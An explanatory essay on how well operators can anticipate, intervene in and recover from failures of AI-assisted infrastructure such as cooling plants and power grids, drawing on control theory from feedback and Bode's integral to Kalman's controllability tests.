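# How far humans can predict and control AI-run infrastructure they only partly understand

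## What is AI-run infrastructure, and what about it do people not understand?

AI-run infrastructure is infrastructure in which software trained on data makes, or helps people make, some of the decisions that keep a service running, such as how cold to run the water in a cooling plant, which lines of a power grid to connect, or where to send the vehicles in a fleet. Older automation, such as thermostats, autopilots and the devices that disconnect faulty power lines, ran for decades on rules that engineers had written and could read. With machine learning, part of the decision comes from a model fitted to data, and the people responsible for the service often cannot fully explain the model's output. They still have to foresee its failures, step in when it goes wrong, and restore the service afterwards.

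### One control cycle

A chiller plant, for example, makes cold water to cool a large building. It repeats the same cycle every few minutes. Sensors measure the temperature of the water going out and coming back, the speed of the pumps, the weather and the electricity draw. Software predicts how much heat the building will give off over the next half hour or so, and uses that prediction to choose a *setpoint*, a target value such as 8 °C for the outgoing water. Simpler equipment then opens valves and changes compressor speeds to bring the water to 8 °C and hold it there. The sensors measure again, and the software checks the result against its prediction and against the *constraints*, which are limits on actions and measured values (water no warmer than 12 °C, say, or no compressor restart within ten minutes of a stop).

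The equipment that holds the setpoint is usually a feedback loop that does no learning. The standard kind is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as reacting to current, accumulated and changing errors. If the water is half a degree too warm, the controller opens the valve a little. If the water has stayed too warm for ten minutes, the controller opens the valve further, and if the water is already cooling fast, it eases the valve back. A more advanced method, model predictive control, uses an explicit model of the plant to work out the best actions over a short period ahead, and repeats the calculation every cycle. Engineers can write such a model from physics.

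A *learned controller* is software that chooses control actions using a model or policy trained on data instead of rules written by engineers. It normally handles the predicting and choosing in the middle of the cycle, while the old loop still operates the valves. Some learned controllers contain a trained model of the plant. They try candidate setpoints on the model and pick the one with the lowest predicted energy use that respects the constraints. Others contain a trained policy, which maps measurements straight to a setpoint without a search. A policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Rawat notes that these algorithms can settle on an inferior policy with no diagnostic sign of it.

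If a neural network predicts tomorrow's electricity demand and a person decides what to do about it, the network is not a learned controller in this sense. Much of what utilities call AI is forecasting of this kind.

Engineers call whatever the controller runs the *plant*, whether that is a set of chillers and pipes, a grid, a computing network or a vehicle fleet. An *operator* is a person who is responsible for watching the plant and can change or stop what its controller does. When the operator switches off a learned controller, the *fallback* takes over, which is either a simpler set of rules or manual operation. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, here to operate or repair a plant, for instance by reading logs, typing commands and restarting servers. An agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, so its possible actions are much harder to list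 in advance than those of a chiller controller, which picks numbers from a range that its designers fixed.

*Predictability* is how well people can say in advance what a system will do and when it will fail. *Observability* is whether the measurements are enough to work out the system's current internal state. For example, a clogged heat exchanger and a drifting sensor can produce the same readings on a chiller, so operators can't tell from the readings alone which fault it has. *Controllability*, in the textbook sense, means that the available actions can bring the system to a wanted state. In practice, people must also be able to do this in time. *Recoverability* is whether, and how fast, they can restore service after a failure. Problems often come from *distribution shift*, in which conditions become different from those in the training data, such as a heat wave hotter than any the site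 has recorded. Problems can also come from a *common-cause failure*, in which one event, such as a lost data link or a bad software update, makes many units fail or need human help at the same time.

Anticipating a failure, intervening in it and recovering from it are separate tasks, and a plant's staff can be good at one and bad at another. An operator may know that a controller does badly in heat waves but have no way to take over quickly enough. In another case, nobody foresees the failure, but someone switches to the fallback within a minute and the building stays cool. The switch may also work, but leave the plant with nobody who can run the chillers by hand because the last person who knew how retired two years ago.

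Intervention has the simplest arithmetic. If a fault will push the plant past a constraint after a time *T*, the operator has to notice it, diagnose it and act, and the plant has to respond, all before then:

*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(act) + *t*(respond) < *T*

Suppose the plant's tanks hold enough cold water for twenty minutes. An operator takes eight minutes to notice a problem, five to diagnose it and one to make the switch, and the chillers take another ten to respond. The cooling arrives four minutes late, though no single step was slow. A better alarm would help the operator notice sooner, and a better explanation might shorten the diagnosis. A bigger tank would lengthen *T*, the time available, without requiring anyone to understand the AI.

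### Where understanding runs out

People who say that nobody understands an AI-run plant may mean several things, and the remedies differ.

The best-known gap in people's understanding is why the model chose a particular action. When the setpoint drops from 8 °C to 6.5 °C on a mild afternoon, the operator can see the model's inputs and outputs, but no one can read the fitted numbers that connect them as reasons. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey of the industry, and it combines two kinds of problem. A utility can keep a record of what the system read and did by storing the inputs, the outputs and the exact version of the model. Finding out why the system acted is harder,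 because even a complete log does not contain the reason.

Replaying the event is also difficult. In *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, Dvorackova (2026) says AI systems are hard to reproduce because their models are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs, and because their behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies. If someone updates any of these between the incident and the inquiry, the investigators are testing a different system from the one that failed.

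Even if every model were transparent, people would still not know how the physical system responds. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (December 2024), reports that cheap land has brought a sharp rise in requests to connect solar parks to one part of TenneT's 110-kilovolt network in the Netherlands. Operators there now face flow patterns dominated by generation, which are new to them. Machine learning did not cause this change, but a model trained on the earlier years of such a grid would face a distribution shift just as the operators' experience went out of date, so neither would be much of a check on the other.

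People can also fail to understand how controllers affect one another. Imagine that the chiller controller lets the water warm slightly to save power. The ventilation controller, built by other people, detects warmer air and speeds up the fans, which add heat and draw more power than the chillers saved. Each controller does what its designers wanted, and an operator could have full documentation of both without seeing the loop. At the scale of a country, the loop is longer. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid and communications networks while itself depending on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable some of the software that people would want to use to end it.

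The three kinds of ignorance match fairly closely what *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) says an overseer has to know: the system's inputs and outputs, its design, components and subsystem interactions, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change. The paper lists explainability tools among the things that help overseers understand the system, but these tools mainly explain the model. An operator could get a fully accurate explanation of why the setpoint fell and still learn nothing about the fans.

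People can also fail to understand infrastructure that has no learned controller. Language models can write ordinary control software faster than people can review it. The finished program may contain no trained model, and every line of it is open to inspection, but if nobody has inspected it, people may understand it not much better than they would a neural network. Manheim and Homewood note that developers can run unit tests on the code a language model writes for a complex system, or sometimes formally prove properties of it. They argue that watching the changes in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even people who actively develop a system very often do not understand what a change to it will do. The problem is worse for old code whose developers have moved on. Their argument rests on experience with software in general, not on measurements from grids or water plants. It suggests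 that oversight will have to rely mostly on tests and proofs, though a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

### From advice to direct control

How much these gaps matter depends on what people let the software do. In an advisory role, it gives information or recommendations, and a person carries out the action. With more authority, it prepares a specific action and waits for a person to approve it. When it has direct control, it acts and a person watches.

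Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, divide control between people and software a little differently. Their group includes staff of the Dutch and French grid operators and the Swiss railways. Under AI-assisted full human control, the software may gather and integrate information and suggest a choice, but only the human carries it out. In joint decision-making, both the software and the operator can observe, decide and act, so each has to keep track of what the other is doing. Approval is a cautious version of this, in which the software makes a specific proposal and the operator accepts, rejects or modifies it. Under full AI-based control, the software performs simple, self-contained functions that the operator combines into larger tasks, ideally without having to examine how they work. If a fault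 occurs, the system must be able to return to a lower level of automation where a person can intervene in fine detail. This is a demanding condition because it requires someone who can still do the work at that level of detail.

A known weakness of scales like this one is that they record who acts but very little about who understands. Manheim and Homewood attribute this to treating decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with the human either inside or outside it. They argue that most of the complexity lies in orienting, or making sense of the situation, and that critics' complaints about levels of autonomy (lost awareness, changed context, misplaced trust) are largely about failures at this stage. Two control rooms can sit at the same level on paper even if the operators in only one of them could explain the proposal on the screen.

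### How much AI runs in 2026

The best-documented case of AI in a transmission control room is TenneT's GridOptions. It suggests ways to relieve congestion but leaves the decision to operators. Congestion occurs when a line would carry more power than it safely can. Operators can sometimes fix this at little cost by changing how lines connect inside substations, so that current takes other paths. The number of possible combinations is enormous, and operators tend to know a handful of them.

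Viebahn and colleagues designed the tool for a process that starts the evening before each business day, on an area with nine controllable substations. It works from forecasts of the next day's generation and demand. The full method runs roughly as follows:

1. A fast approximate calculation gives the load on every line for each permitted configuration and time step, both with everything in service and with any one element out.
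2. A filter keeps the configurations that stay within limits for the longest stretches of the day.
3. The software builds a graph in which each node is a configuration at a given time and each link has a cost for moving to the next. The cheapest path through the graph is a plan for the whole day.
4. It repeats this with many random weightings of the objectives, which include low line loading, few switching times and few departures from the normal layout, and then picks some 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another.
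5. The simulator that operators already use recalculates those plans with the full equations, and the operator compares them on a dashboard and chooses.

In the first deployment TenneT did not run all of this every day, partly because of computing time and partly because a fresh set of plans each morning would have overloaded the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it to a real grid. Instead, TenneT fixed a shortlist, and the daily run only calculates how those plans would perform under the new forecast. The list changes less often, for example about once a month, after the developers have gone through new candidates with the operators. TenneT presumably gave up some performance this way, since the best plan for a given day may not be on the list, but the operators had already thought about the plans they were choosing from.

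Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. This figure is best read as early experience, because they left the systematic analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

GridOptions uses search and optimisation, not a learned controller, and its developers mention machine learning only as one possible way to speed it up later. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes it as dynamic programming combined with domain-specific heuristics. Leyli-abadi and colleagues nevertheless call it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission system operator, the kind of company that runs a high-voltage grid. Whether that is right depends on how broadly one defines "AI". Either way, the leading example from transmission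 is evidence about good advice, and we can learn very little from it about how operators cope with a trained model that acts. The same researchers wrote in 2025 that the deployment of such tools in these control rooms was still at a very early stage, and they want the present version shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more autonomous mode.

Reporting on American utilities in 2026 gives a broader but shallower picture. The editor's introduction to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade publication's coverage, lists deep learning for load and weather forecasts, managing vegetation near power lines, demand response (getting customers to shift their consumption) and coordinating small generators and batteries. Wilden's article from October names demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs, and adds that uneven outputs, or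 outputs that nobody can audit, hold back wider use. Forecasting and ranking provide advice, while demand response and battery coordination can come closer to direct control, depending on whether the software sends the signals itself, which cannot be determined from a list of applications. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* likewise describes a range of uses across US critical infrastructure, from analytics dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, decision-support tools made of several AI agents.

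On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit of how electric, gas and water utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order gave the utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI and to disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the utilities will also have to report twice a year, under one of the first such rules in the country. The regulators' concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

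The uses reported when the audit opened are mild by comparison. Utility Dive described models that predict outages and electricity use, a system called GridCARE that helps National Grid free up connection capacity for large customers, and software that the New York Power Authority uses to analyse drone data on vegetation. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, named customer service, inspections, mapping and the early detection of equipment problems. All of these inform people or help them plan, and none directly changes a plant's setpoints. But the commission's definition of AI is wide, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. It would include GridOptions and, read literally, might include some quite old optimisation software. The inventory would be more useful for judging how far AI runs the utilities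 if it recorded whether each system advises, waits for approval or acts on its own.

Trained software directly controls Google's data-centre cooling and Waymo's driverless fleet, among other systems, but its documented uses on the grid are mostly advisory. Utilities also change slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Introducing *Why can't utilities innovate?*, a conversation with people from the utility PG&E and from Microsoft, Roberts (2026) observes that every utility wants to be third in line for a new grid technology, which leaves better software, among other things, stuck in pilot projects.

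By comparison, the Carnegie paper, published on December 3, 2026, can seem exaggerated. Pendleton and colleagues argue that critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core operations, and that as AI gradually replaces human labour, it will leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and became exposed to cyber threats they are still struggling with. That evidence comes from a different technology, and Pendleton and colleagues expect the loss of opportunities to intervene in the coming years but have not measured it.

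Their worry about dependence also applies to AI that has no direct control. A utility that forecasts demand with a neural network, and has let go the staff who used to do it by hand, depends on that network even though a person signs off on every decision. If the forecast is badly wrong, the operator who approves the resulting schedule has nothing to check it against. It is therefore worth establishing whether a system only advises, but this shows only who acts, not whether that person could have reached a different conclusion.

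### Oversight and control

Regulators and companies often answer such concerns by promising human oversight or human control, as if they were the same thing. Manheim and Homewood distinguish them by timing and kind. Control aims to prevent failures and happens before or during operation, as part of running the system. Examples are a programmed limit, an interlock, and a person who can stop an action before it takes effect. Oversight aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to avoid future ones. It happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, through audits, incident reports, liability and the review of logs. Preventive oversight always needs a control as well, because an alarm that flags an anomaly prevents nothing unless somebody can act on it.

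By this standard, the New York audit is oversight. It may change how utilities behave, but it will not stop a particular bad setpoint. The constraint check in the chiller plant is control, and so is the TenneT operator's choice among plans, because the operator chooses before any switching happens.

Whether a person controls a system or only oversees it sometimes depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the line and the inspector count as one system, it has a human in the loop and therefore a control, but if they count as two, the inspector is overseeing a machine that has already made its mistakes. Manheim and Homewood regard the classification as a management decision with practical consequences, and ask companies to state it openly, along with the assumptions that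 make the method work and the ways it can fail.

Putting a person in the loop is not enough to ensure control. If that person only approves what the computer has already determined, Manheim and Homewood see a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. Effective oversight requires someone who understands the system and its outputs and can intervene before the harm occurs, which is the same condition as the cold-water tank inequality. Some machinery works too fast for anyone to do this. Their example is fuel injection in a car engine, an older kind of automation that does not learn. Engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance, which is possible because they can specify all the relevant systems and situations.

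With a learned controller on a changing grid, that specification is in doubt. Manheim and Homewood cite early control theory to argue that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback, and conclude that designing controls to limit failures will be impossible if the context changes or nobody has bounded the scope of action. "Impossible" is probably too strong in general. Engineers routinely keep systems within limits without knowing every parameter, and for some classes of system, control theory gives exact results on how much they need to know.

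## Can people control a system they do not fully understand?

Engineers controlled machines long before they had a theory of control. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) describes the centrifugal governor, which regulated the pressure and distance between millstones in windmills from the 17th century and which James Watt later used to hold steam engines at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outwards and moves a valve, which slows the engine. James Maxwell gave the first definitive mathematical description of Watt's governor only in 1868. Until then, people ran steam engines without equations for the governor. They also didn't need exact figures for the friction in the bearings or the quality of the coal, because the governor responded to changes in speed whatever their cause.

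### What feedback does without a model

*Feedback* means measuring the output, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference. Suppose the controller multiplies that difference by a gain *K*, and the plant multiplies the controller's action by a gain *P*. Then

output = *P* × *K* × (target − output)

If *L* stands for the combined gain *P* × *K*, collecting the output terms on one side gives

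output = *L* / (1 + *L*) × target

With *L* = 100, the output is 100/101 of the target, or 99.0%. If the plant loses half its strength, perhaps because a pump has worn, *L* falls to 50 and the output drops by only about 1%, to 50/51 of the target, or 98.0%. A controller without feedback would send the same command and get half the output. Feedback makes up for most of the loss without anyone having to know that the pump has worn or by how much.

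The same arithmetic applies to disturbances. If extra heat would warm the water by 1 °C without feedback, the loop reduces the rise to about 0.01 °C by multiplying it by 1/(1 + *L*), which engineers call the *sensitivity*, *S*. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström says in his lecture *The Feedback Amplifier* that feedback can make "good systems from bad components".

Feedback provides the best argument that people can control what they don't fully understand, and it is a strong one. But they still need to know some things about the plant, including the direction of its response. If they believe that opening a valve cools the water when it actually warms it, feedback makes every error worse. They also need an accurate sensor. Feedback brings the *measured* output to the target, so if the thermometer reads a degree low, the loop will hold the water a degree too warm, and a higher gain will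 not help.

A feedback loop also does not correct a bad target it is given. In the chiller plant, the old valve loop makes up for people's ignorance of the pipes and pumps, but it will bring the water to 6.5 °C whether or not the learned controller had a good reason to choose that temperature. An outer loop can correct the setpoint by comparing room temperatures or energy use with what people want, but only after a bad choice has shown up in those measurements.

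### Delay and the waterbed effect

Delay is the main reason a larger *L* isn't always better, even though the formula implies that it is. Suppose the water is 1 °C too warm, and at each step the controller removes an amount equal to the error it has measured. With an up-to-date reading, the error is gone after one step. If every reading is one step old, the controller keeps cooling after the water has reached its target, and the error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. With the same delay, removing one and a half times the measured error makes the swings grow, although the water would still settle if the readings were up to date. If the controller removes only a quarter of the measured error, the water settles, but slowly.

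Engineers usually analyse this by frequency. The correction has time to oppose a disturbance that comes and goes slowly, but with a faster one it can arrive half a cycle late, a lag of 180 degrees, and push in the same direction as the disturbance. If the loop's gain is still 1 at that frequency, *L* equals −1, and the 1 + *L* in the formula becomes zero. Machine Design's *A Refresher Course in Control Theory* defines the *phase margin* as how far the lag is from 180 degrees at the frequency where the gain is 1. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Together, the two margins measure how wrong people can be about a plant and still control it.

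So *L* has to be large for slow disturbances and drop below 1 before the lag becomes dangerous. Hendrik Bode showed that this has an unavoidable cost. For a stable plant and controller whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0

where ω is frequency. The logarithm is negative wherever feedback shrinks disturbances and positive wherever it amplifies them, and the total must be zero. Imagine that a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, and that the hardware can respond accurately up to 4 radians per second. If the controller spreads the cost evenly over the rest of that range, it amplifies disturbances there about 2.2 times. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface somewhere else.

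In *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, the Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that the designer can't spread the dirt as thinly as they like over an infinite range of frequencies, because no physical loop responds accurately beyond some *available bandwidth*, set by its sensors, computers and moving parts. The whole trade-off has to take place below that limit.

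The trade-off is worse if the plant is unstable, meaning that a small deviation grows by itself without control. If the deviation grows as *e*^(*pt*), the right-hand side of Bode's equation becomes π*p* instead of zero. Stein uses this to explain why people can balance a long stick on a hand but not a short one. For a stick with its weight at the top, *p* is the square root of gravity divided by length, so a short stick falls faster. A person can make useful corrections up to about 10–15 radians per second, or roughly two cycles per second. The smallest possible amplification is *e*^(π*p*/Ω), where Ω is the available bandwidth. If Ω is 12, the amplification is at least 2.3 for a one-metre stick and about 13 for a ten-centimetre stick. At 13-fold amplification, even a tiny tremor is enough to make the stick fall.

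Stein's main engineering case is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and a control system that did not learn. In some flight conditions, deviations in its pitch grew at a rate *p* of about 6 per second, while the flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Several teams used formal optimisation methods and discovered only late that the aircraft was almost too unstable to control with the hardware they had. Stein reached the same conclusion from Bode's integral without designing a controller. Given the performance the designers wanted, any controller would have to amplify some disturbances at least 1.75 times, and the best phase margin would be about 35 degrees, against a military requirement of 45. The X-29 flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. It then completed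 374 flights without incident, so a design can fall short of its required safety margin and still work. Engineers can also sometimes establish the limits of control from two or three measured numbers, long before they have a full model.

Stein stresses that the integral applies to every controller, however it was designed. Applying it to a neural network takes some care, because the theorem assumes a linear response that does not change over time, and a network's response is approximately linear only near a given operating point. For digital controllers, Emami-Naeini and de Roover's *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) derives a discrete-time version, which depends on the plant's unstable modes. In a companion paper on continuous time, they relate the constraint to how much faster the plant responds with the controller than without it. This suggests that if a learned controller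 in a fast loop has halved the slow swings its developers were measuring, somebody should check the faster ones.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

In 1978 John Doyle proved that an optimal controller need not be safe. He studied the standard LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control problem, in which the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the controller minimizes a penalty that grows with the square of the deviations and of the control effort. In the optimal solution, a filter estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator acts on the estimate. If the regulator could measure the whole state directly, the optimal design would be guaranteed to stay stable if its gain fell to just over half its designed value or rose without limit, and to tolerate 60 degrees of extra phase lag. Doyle found an example with two state variables in which these guarantees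 no longer hold once the regulator has to rely on the filter.

The example has two adjustable numbers, *q* for how heavily the cost penalises deviations and σ for how strong the disturbances are. Let *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ), and suppose the plant's real gain is *m* times the gain that the designers assumed. The loop can be stable only if

*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0 and 1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0

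Both conditions hold when *m* = 1, that is, when the designers were exactly right. But if *q* and σ are both 10,000, *df* is about 10,400. The first condition then fails if the plant is about 1% weaker than assumed, and the second fails if it is 0.01% stronger. Raising *q* and σ further can make both margins arbitrarily small.

This matters for learned controllers because reinforcement learning can be given the same problem. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a digital version of Doyle's example, where the optimal controller becomes unstable if the gain rises by 0.07% or falls by 2%. A learning algorithm that fully minimised the cost function would produce a controller with the same margins. Even the best policy is dangerous because the cost function measures performance only on the plant used in training. The paper notes that stable plants can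 also have poor margins, and that the established remedies all require a model of the plant.

Doyle's example shows that optimality does not guarantee adequate stability margins, though it does not show that optimal controllers are usually fragile. Engineers therefore have to check the margins of each design. For a linear controller, they can calculate the margins directly. For a neural network, they can estimate them by treating the response as linear near one operating point, or by varying the gain in tests to see when control fails.

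Controllers for fragile plants are also harder to learn from data. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) derives a lower bound on how much recorded data any algorithm needs to find the optimal LQG controller. Plants like Doyle's, and some that first move the wrong way when corrected, need a great deal. The bound still applies when the algorithm is given a longer history of past measurements, a common way to cope with missing ones. These results concern linear plants chosen for their difficulty, and a slow, stable chiller plant may need far less data. Still, they are evidence that a better algorithm cannot always make up for poor knowledge of the plant.

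Tuning can make a whole system fragile, as it can a single loop. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that systems optimised to perform well under expected shocks become very sensitive to design flaws and to shocks nobody planned for. They model a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where sparks fall more often in some places than in others and a fire burns every tree connected to the one it strikes. Starting with bare ground, an algorithm plants one tree at a time wherever doing so raises the expected number of trees left after a fire. The result is a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with small compartments where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. On average, more than 90% of the sites still have trees after a spark. But a single tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks start to fall evenly, large fires become more frequent than small ones.

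A smaller example shows why an optimised system can be fragile. A utility has four repair crews for two regions, and an outage lasts 24 hours divided by the number of crews in the region. The north gets 90% of the storms. The optimised split puts three crews in the north and one in the south, for an average outage of 9.6 hours. An even split gives 12 hours. If the weather changes and the south gets 90% of the storms, the optimised split averages 22.4 hours, while the even split still gives 12. The utility's records from before the change would have shown only that the optimised split looked better.

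A controller trained on past conditions is vulnerable to the same problem when those conditions change, although Carlson and Doyle's evidence comes from a toy model unrelated to machine learning. They say the model is not meant to represent any specific system realistically. But they do see the same pattern in power networks, where protective relays make the grid robust to most disturbances but small events can still set off large cascading failures.

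Critics have mainly attacked another part of the theory, its explanation of why failure sizes follow power laws, in which very large failures are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle get this result in a generalised version of the model only by assuming other power laws at the start. The objection may well be right, but Carlson and Doyle call the power laws the least consequential feature of such systems, and the repair-crew example doesn't need them.

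One suggested remedy is to accept a somewhat lower yield than the maximum. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* develops a similar idea by giving extra weight to avoiding total ruin, and finds that such designs are more robust even if the optimisation contains no errors. An operator could do this without knowing which shock will come, but would have to defend the lower performance in all the years without one. Limits on a learned controller's actions similarly reduce performance when no shock occurs.

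### Whether a right action exists

Sometimes no available action would work, however well people understand the plant. In the 1960s, Rudolf Kalman found exact tests for this in linear systems. Write the plant as d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* lists its *N* state variables, *u* lists the inputs, *A* describes how the variables affect one another, and *B* describes which of them the inputs push. The measurements are *y* = *Cx*. The plant is *controllable*, meaning that some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time, if and only if the matrix

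[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*^(*N*−1)*B*]

has rank *N*, that is, *N* independent columns. *B* contains the directions in which the inputs push directly, *AB* the directions in which the plant's own behaviour then carries that push, and so on. The plant is *observable*, meaning that people can work out its state from the measurements over time, if and only if the rows *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*^(*N*−1), stacked up, also have rank *N*.

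Take two tanks that share one cooling valve. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be their temperatures relative to the surroundings, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the rates at which they drift back to that level:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*a*₁*x*₁ + *u*

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*a*₂*x*₂ + *u*

Here *B* is the column (1, 1) and *AB* is the column (−*a*₁, −*a*₂), which are independent unless *a*₁ = *a*₂. If the tanks are identical, the valve affects both equally and cannot change the difference between them. Observability also fails for identical tanks if the only sensor measures the sum of the two temperatures. Then *C* is the row (1, 1) and *CA* is the row (−*a*₁, −*a*₂), so the operator cannot distinguish 7 °C and 9 °C from 8 °C and 8 °C, however long he watches.

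If the rates differ at all, the plant passes both tests. But if they are 1.00 and 1.01 per hour, the valve would have to move both temperatures by about 240 degrees to make them differ by one degree after an hour of steady input. The tests give only a yes or a no, so they don't show that this control is too weak to be useful. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, argue that almost every system is controllable in the formal sense, so in practice it matters more whether a system is *almost uncontrollable*. They recommend treating almost uncontrollable states as uncontrollable. For almost unobservable states, the corresponding problem is a very small stability margin.

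They also point out that people may be able to bring a system to a state without being able to keep it there. To hold several quantities at chosen setpoints, people need at least as many independent inputs as quantities. Given enough power, the operator with the single valve might briefly bring the two tanks to any pair of temperatures, but could not hold them there.

Balancing a stick clearly shows the gap between Kalman's test and a person's abilities. Liu and Barabási show that the stick passes the test, which matches the everyday experience of balancing one. But in their equations it passes at every length, even ten centimetres. Åström, introducing Stein's article, recalled young control scientists who said after the lecture, "I believed that controllability and observability were the only things that mattered."

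Real inputs also have limits, and with an unstable plant these create a deadline. Let a deviation *x* grow at the rate *px*, and let the strongest available correction be *U*. Once *x* exceeds *U*/*p*, the deviation grows whatever anyone does. If it starts at *x*₀ and nobody acts, it reaches this point after

(1/*p*) × ln(*U* / (*px*₀))

For an unstable plant, this is the time *T* in which the operator must notice, diagnose and act. A deviation that starts at 1% of the recoverable limit leaves the operator 4.6/*p*. Doubling the strength of the correction adds only 0.7/*p*.

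Stein applies the idea to the Chernobyl reactor, which also had no learned controller, in what he calls a very simplified interpretation. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, and a stronger reaction made more steam. Operating policy therefore prohibited sustained running below 700 megawatts of thermal power. On the night of the accident in April 1986, the operators were holding the reactor at 200 megawatts. They had inserted only six to eight control rods, although regulations required at least 30, and had disabled some of the automatic shutdown circuits. When they cut the steam to a turbine for a test, the automatic power controller drove in all three available banks of rods at full speed, but the rods were too few and too slow.

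From the final rise in power, Stein estimates that *p* was between 1.5 and 2 per second, which by the formula would leave two to three seconds to correct a deviation that began at 1% of the limit. He notes that a ten-foot broomstick falls at about the same rate. A person can easily balance one because a hand moves fast enough. At Chernobyl, the speed of the rods limited the correction, so even perfect understanding in those last seconds would probably have come too late. Earlier in the night, an operator who understood the instability could have saved the plant by leaving the shutdown circuits on.

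Even with enough time and strong enough inputs, operators still have to find the right action. Kalman's test proves that a suitable input exists, but calculating it requires *A* and *B*, which people running a plant they only partly understand may not have.

### Known wiring, unknown strengths

People often know which components of a plant affect which others, but not how strongly. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) shows how much people can work out from this alone. It uses an idea from the 1970s called *structural controllability*. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of strengths for its existing links would pass Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all choices do, and the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences.

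The wiring then determines the minimum number of components that need their own signal, called *driver nodes*. One finds the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node where one of these links ends can be controlled by the node where the link starts, and every other node needs its own signal. A chain of any length needs one driver, at its start. A hub connected to three outer nodes needs three drivers, because the hub can control only one outer node independently.

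Liu and colleagues applied this to 37 real networks. In a Texas power grid, about 1,590 of the 4,889 nodes (32.5%) had to be drivers. The share was about 80% in gene regulatory networks and under 5% in some networks inside organisations. The drivers tended not to be the highly connected hubs, and their number depended mainly on how many links each node had, not on where the links led. An operator would find the grid figure discouraging, since nobody has 1,590 independent controls.

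Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject an assumption behind it. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, most nodes keep the same value for ever unless something acts on them. Real components usually drift back towards some resting level, as the two tanks do. The tanks need two independent inputs if *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 0, but one valve passes the test if they drift back at different rates. Adding a term for this drift gives every node a link to itself. These self-links form a complete matching, so the whole network needs only one independent signal. The Texas grid would need one signal instead of about 1,590, but that signal would have to reach every part of the network.

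Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that a grid could be run from a single control neither reasonable nor practical, and take it as a reason to doubt the whole approach. They concede that the original assumption may be reasonable if control acts much faster than the components drift. But a measure that can change more than a thousandfold with this one modelling choice is a poor guide to how many controls a grid needs. Both versions require every node to lie downstream of some input. A wiring diagram can therefore show operators which parts of a plant they cannot reach, and this may be its most dependable use.

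Operators also seldom need full control. Grid operators, for example, need to keep frequency and line loadings within limits, but they don't need to be able to reach every possible combination of states. Gao, Liu and colleagues write in *Target control of complex networks* (2014) that controlling an entire network is typically neither feasible nor necessary. They show that the structural method overestimates the number of driver nodes needed to control a chosen part of a network.

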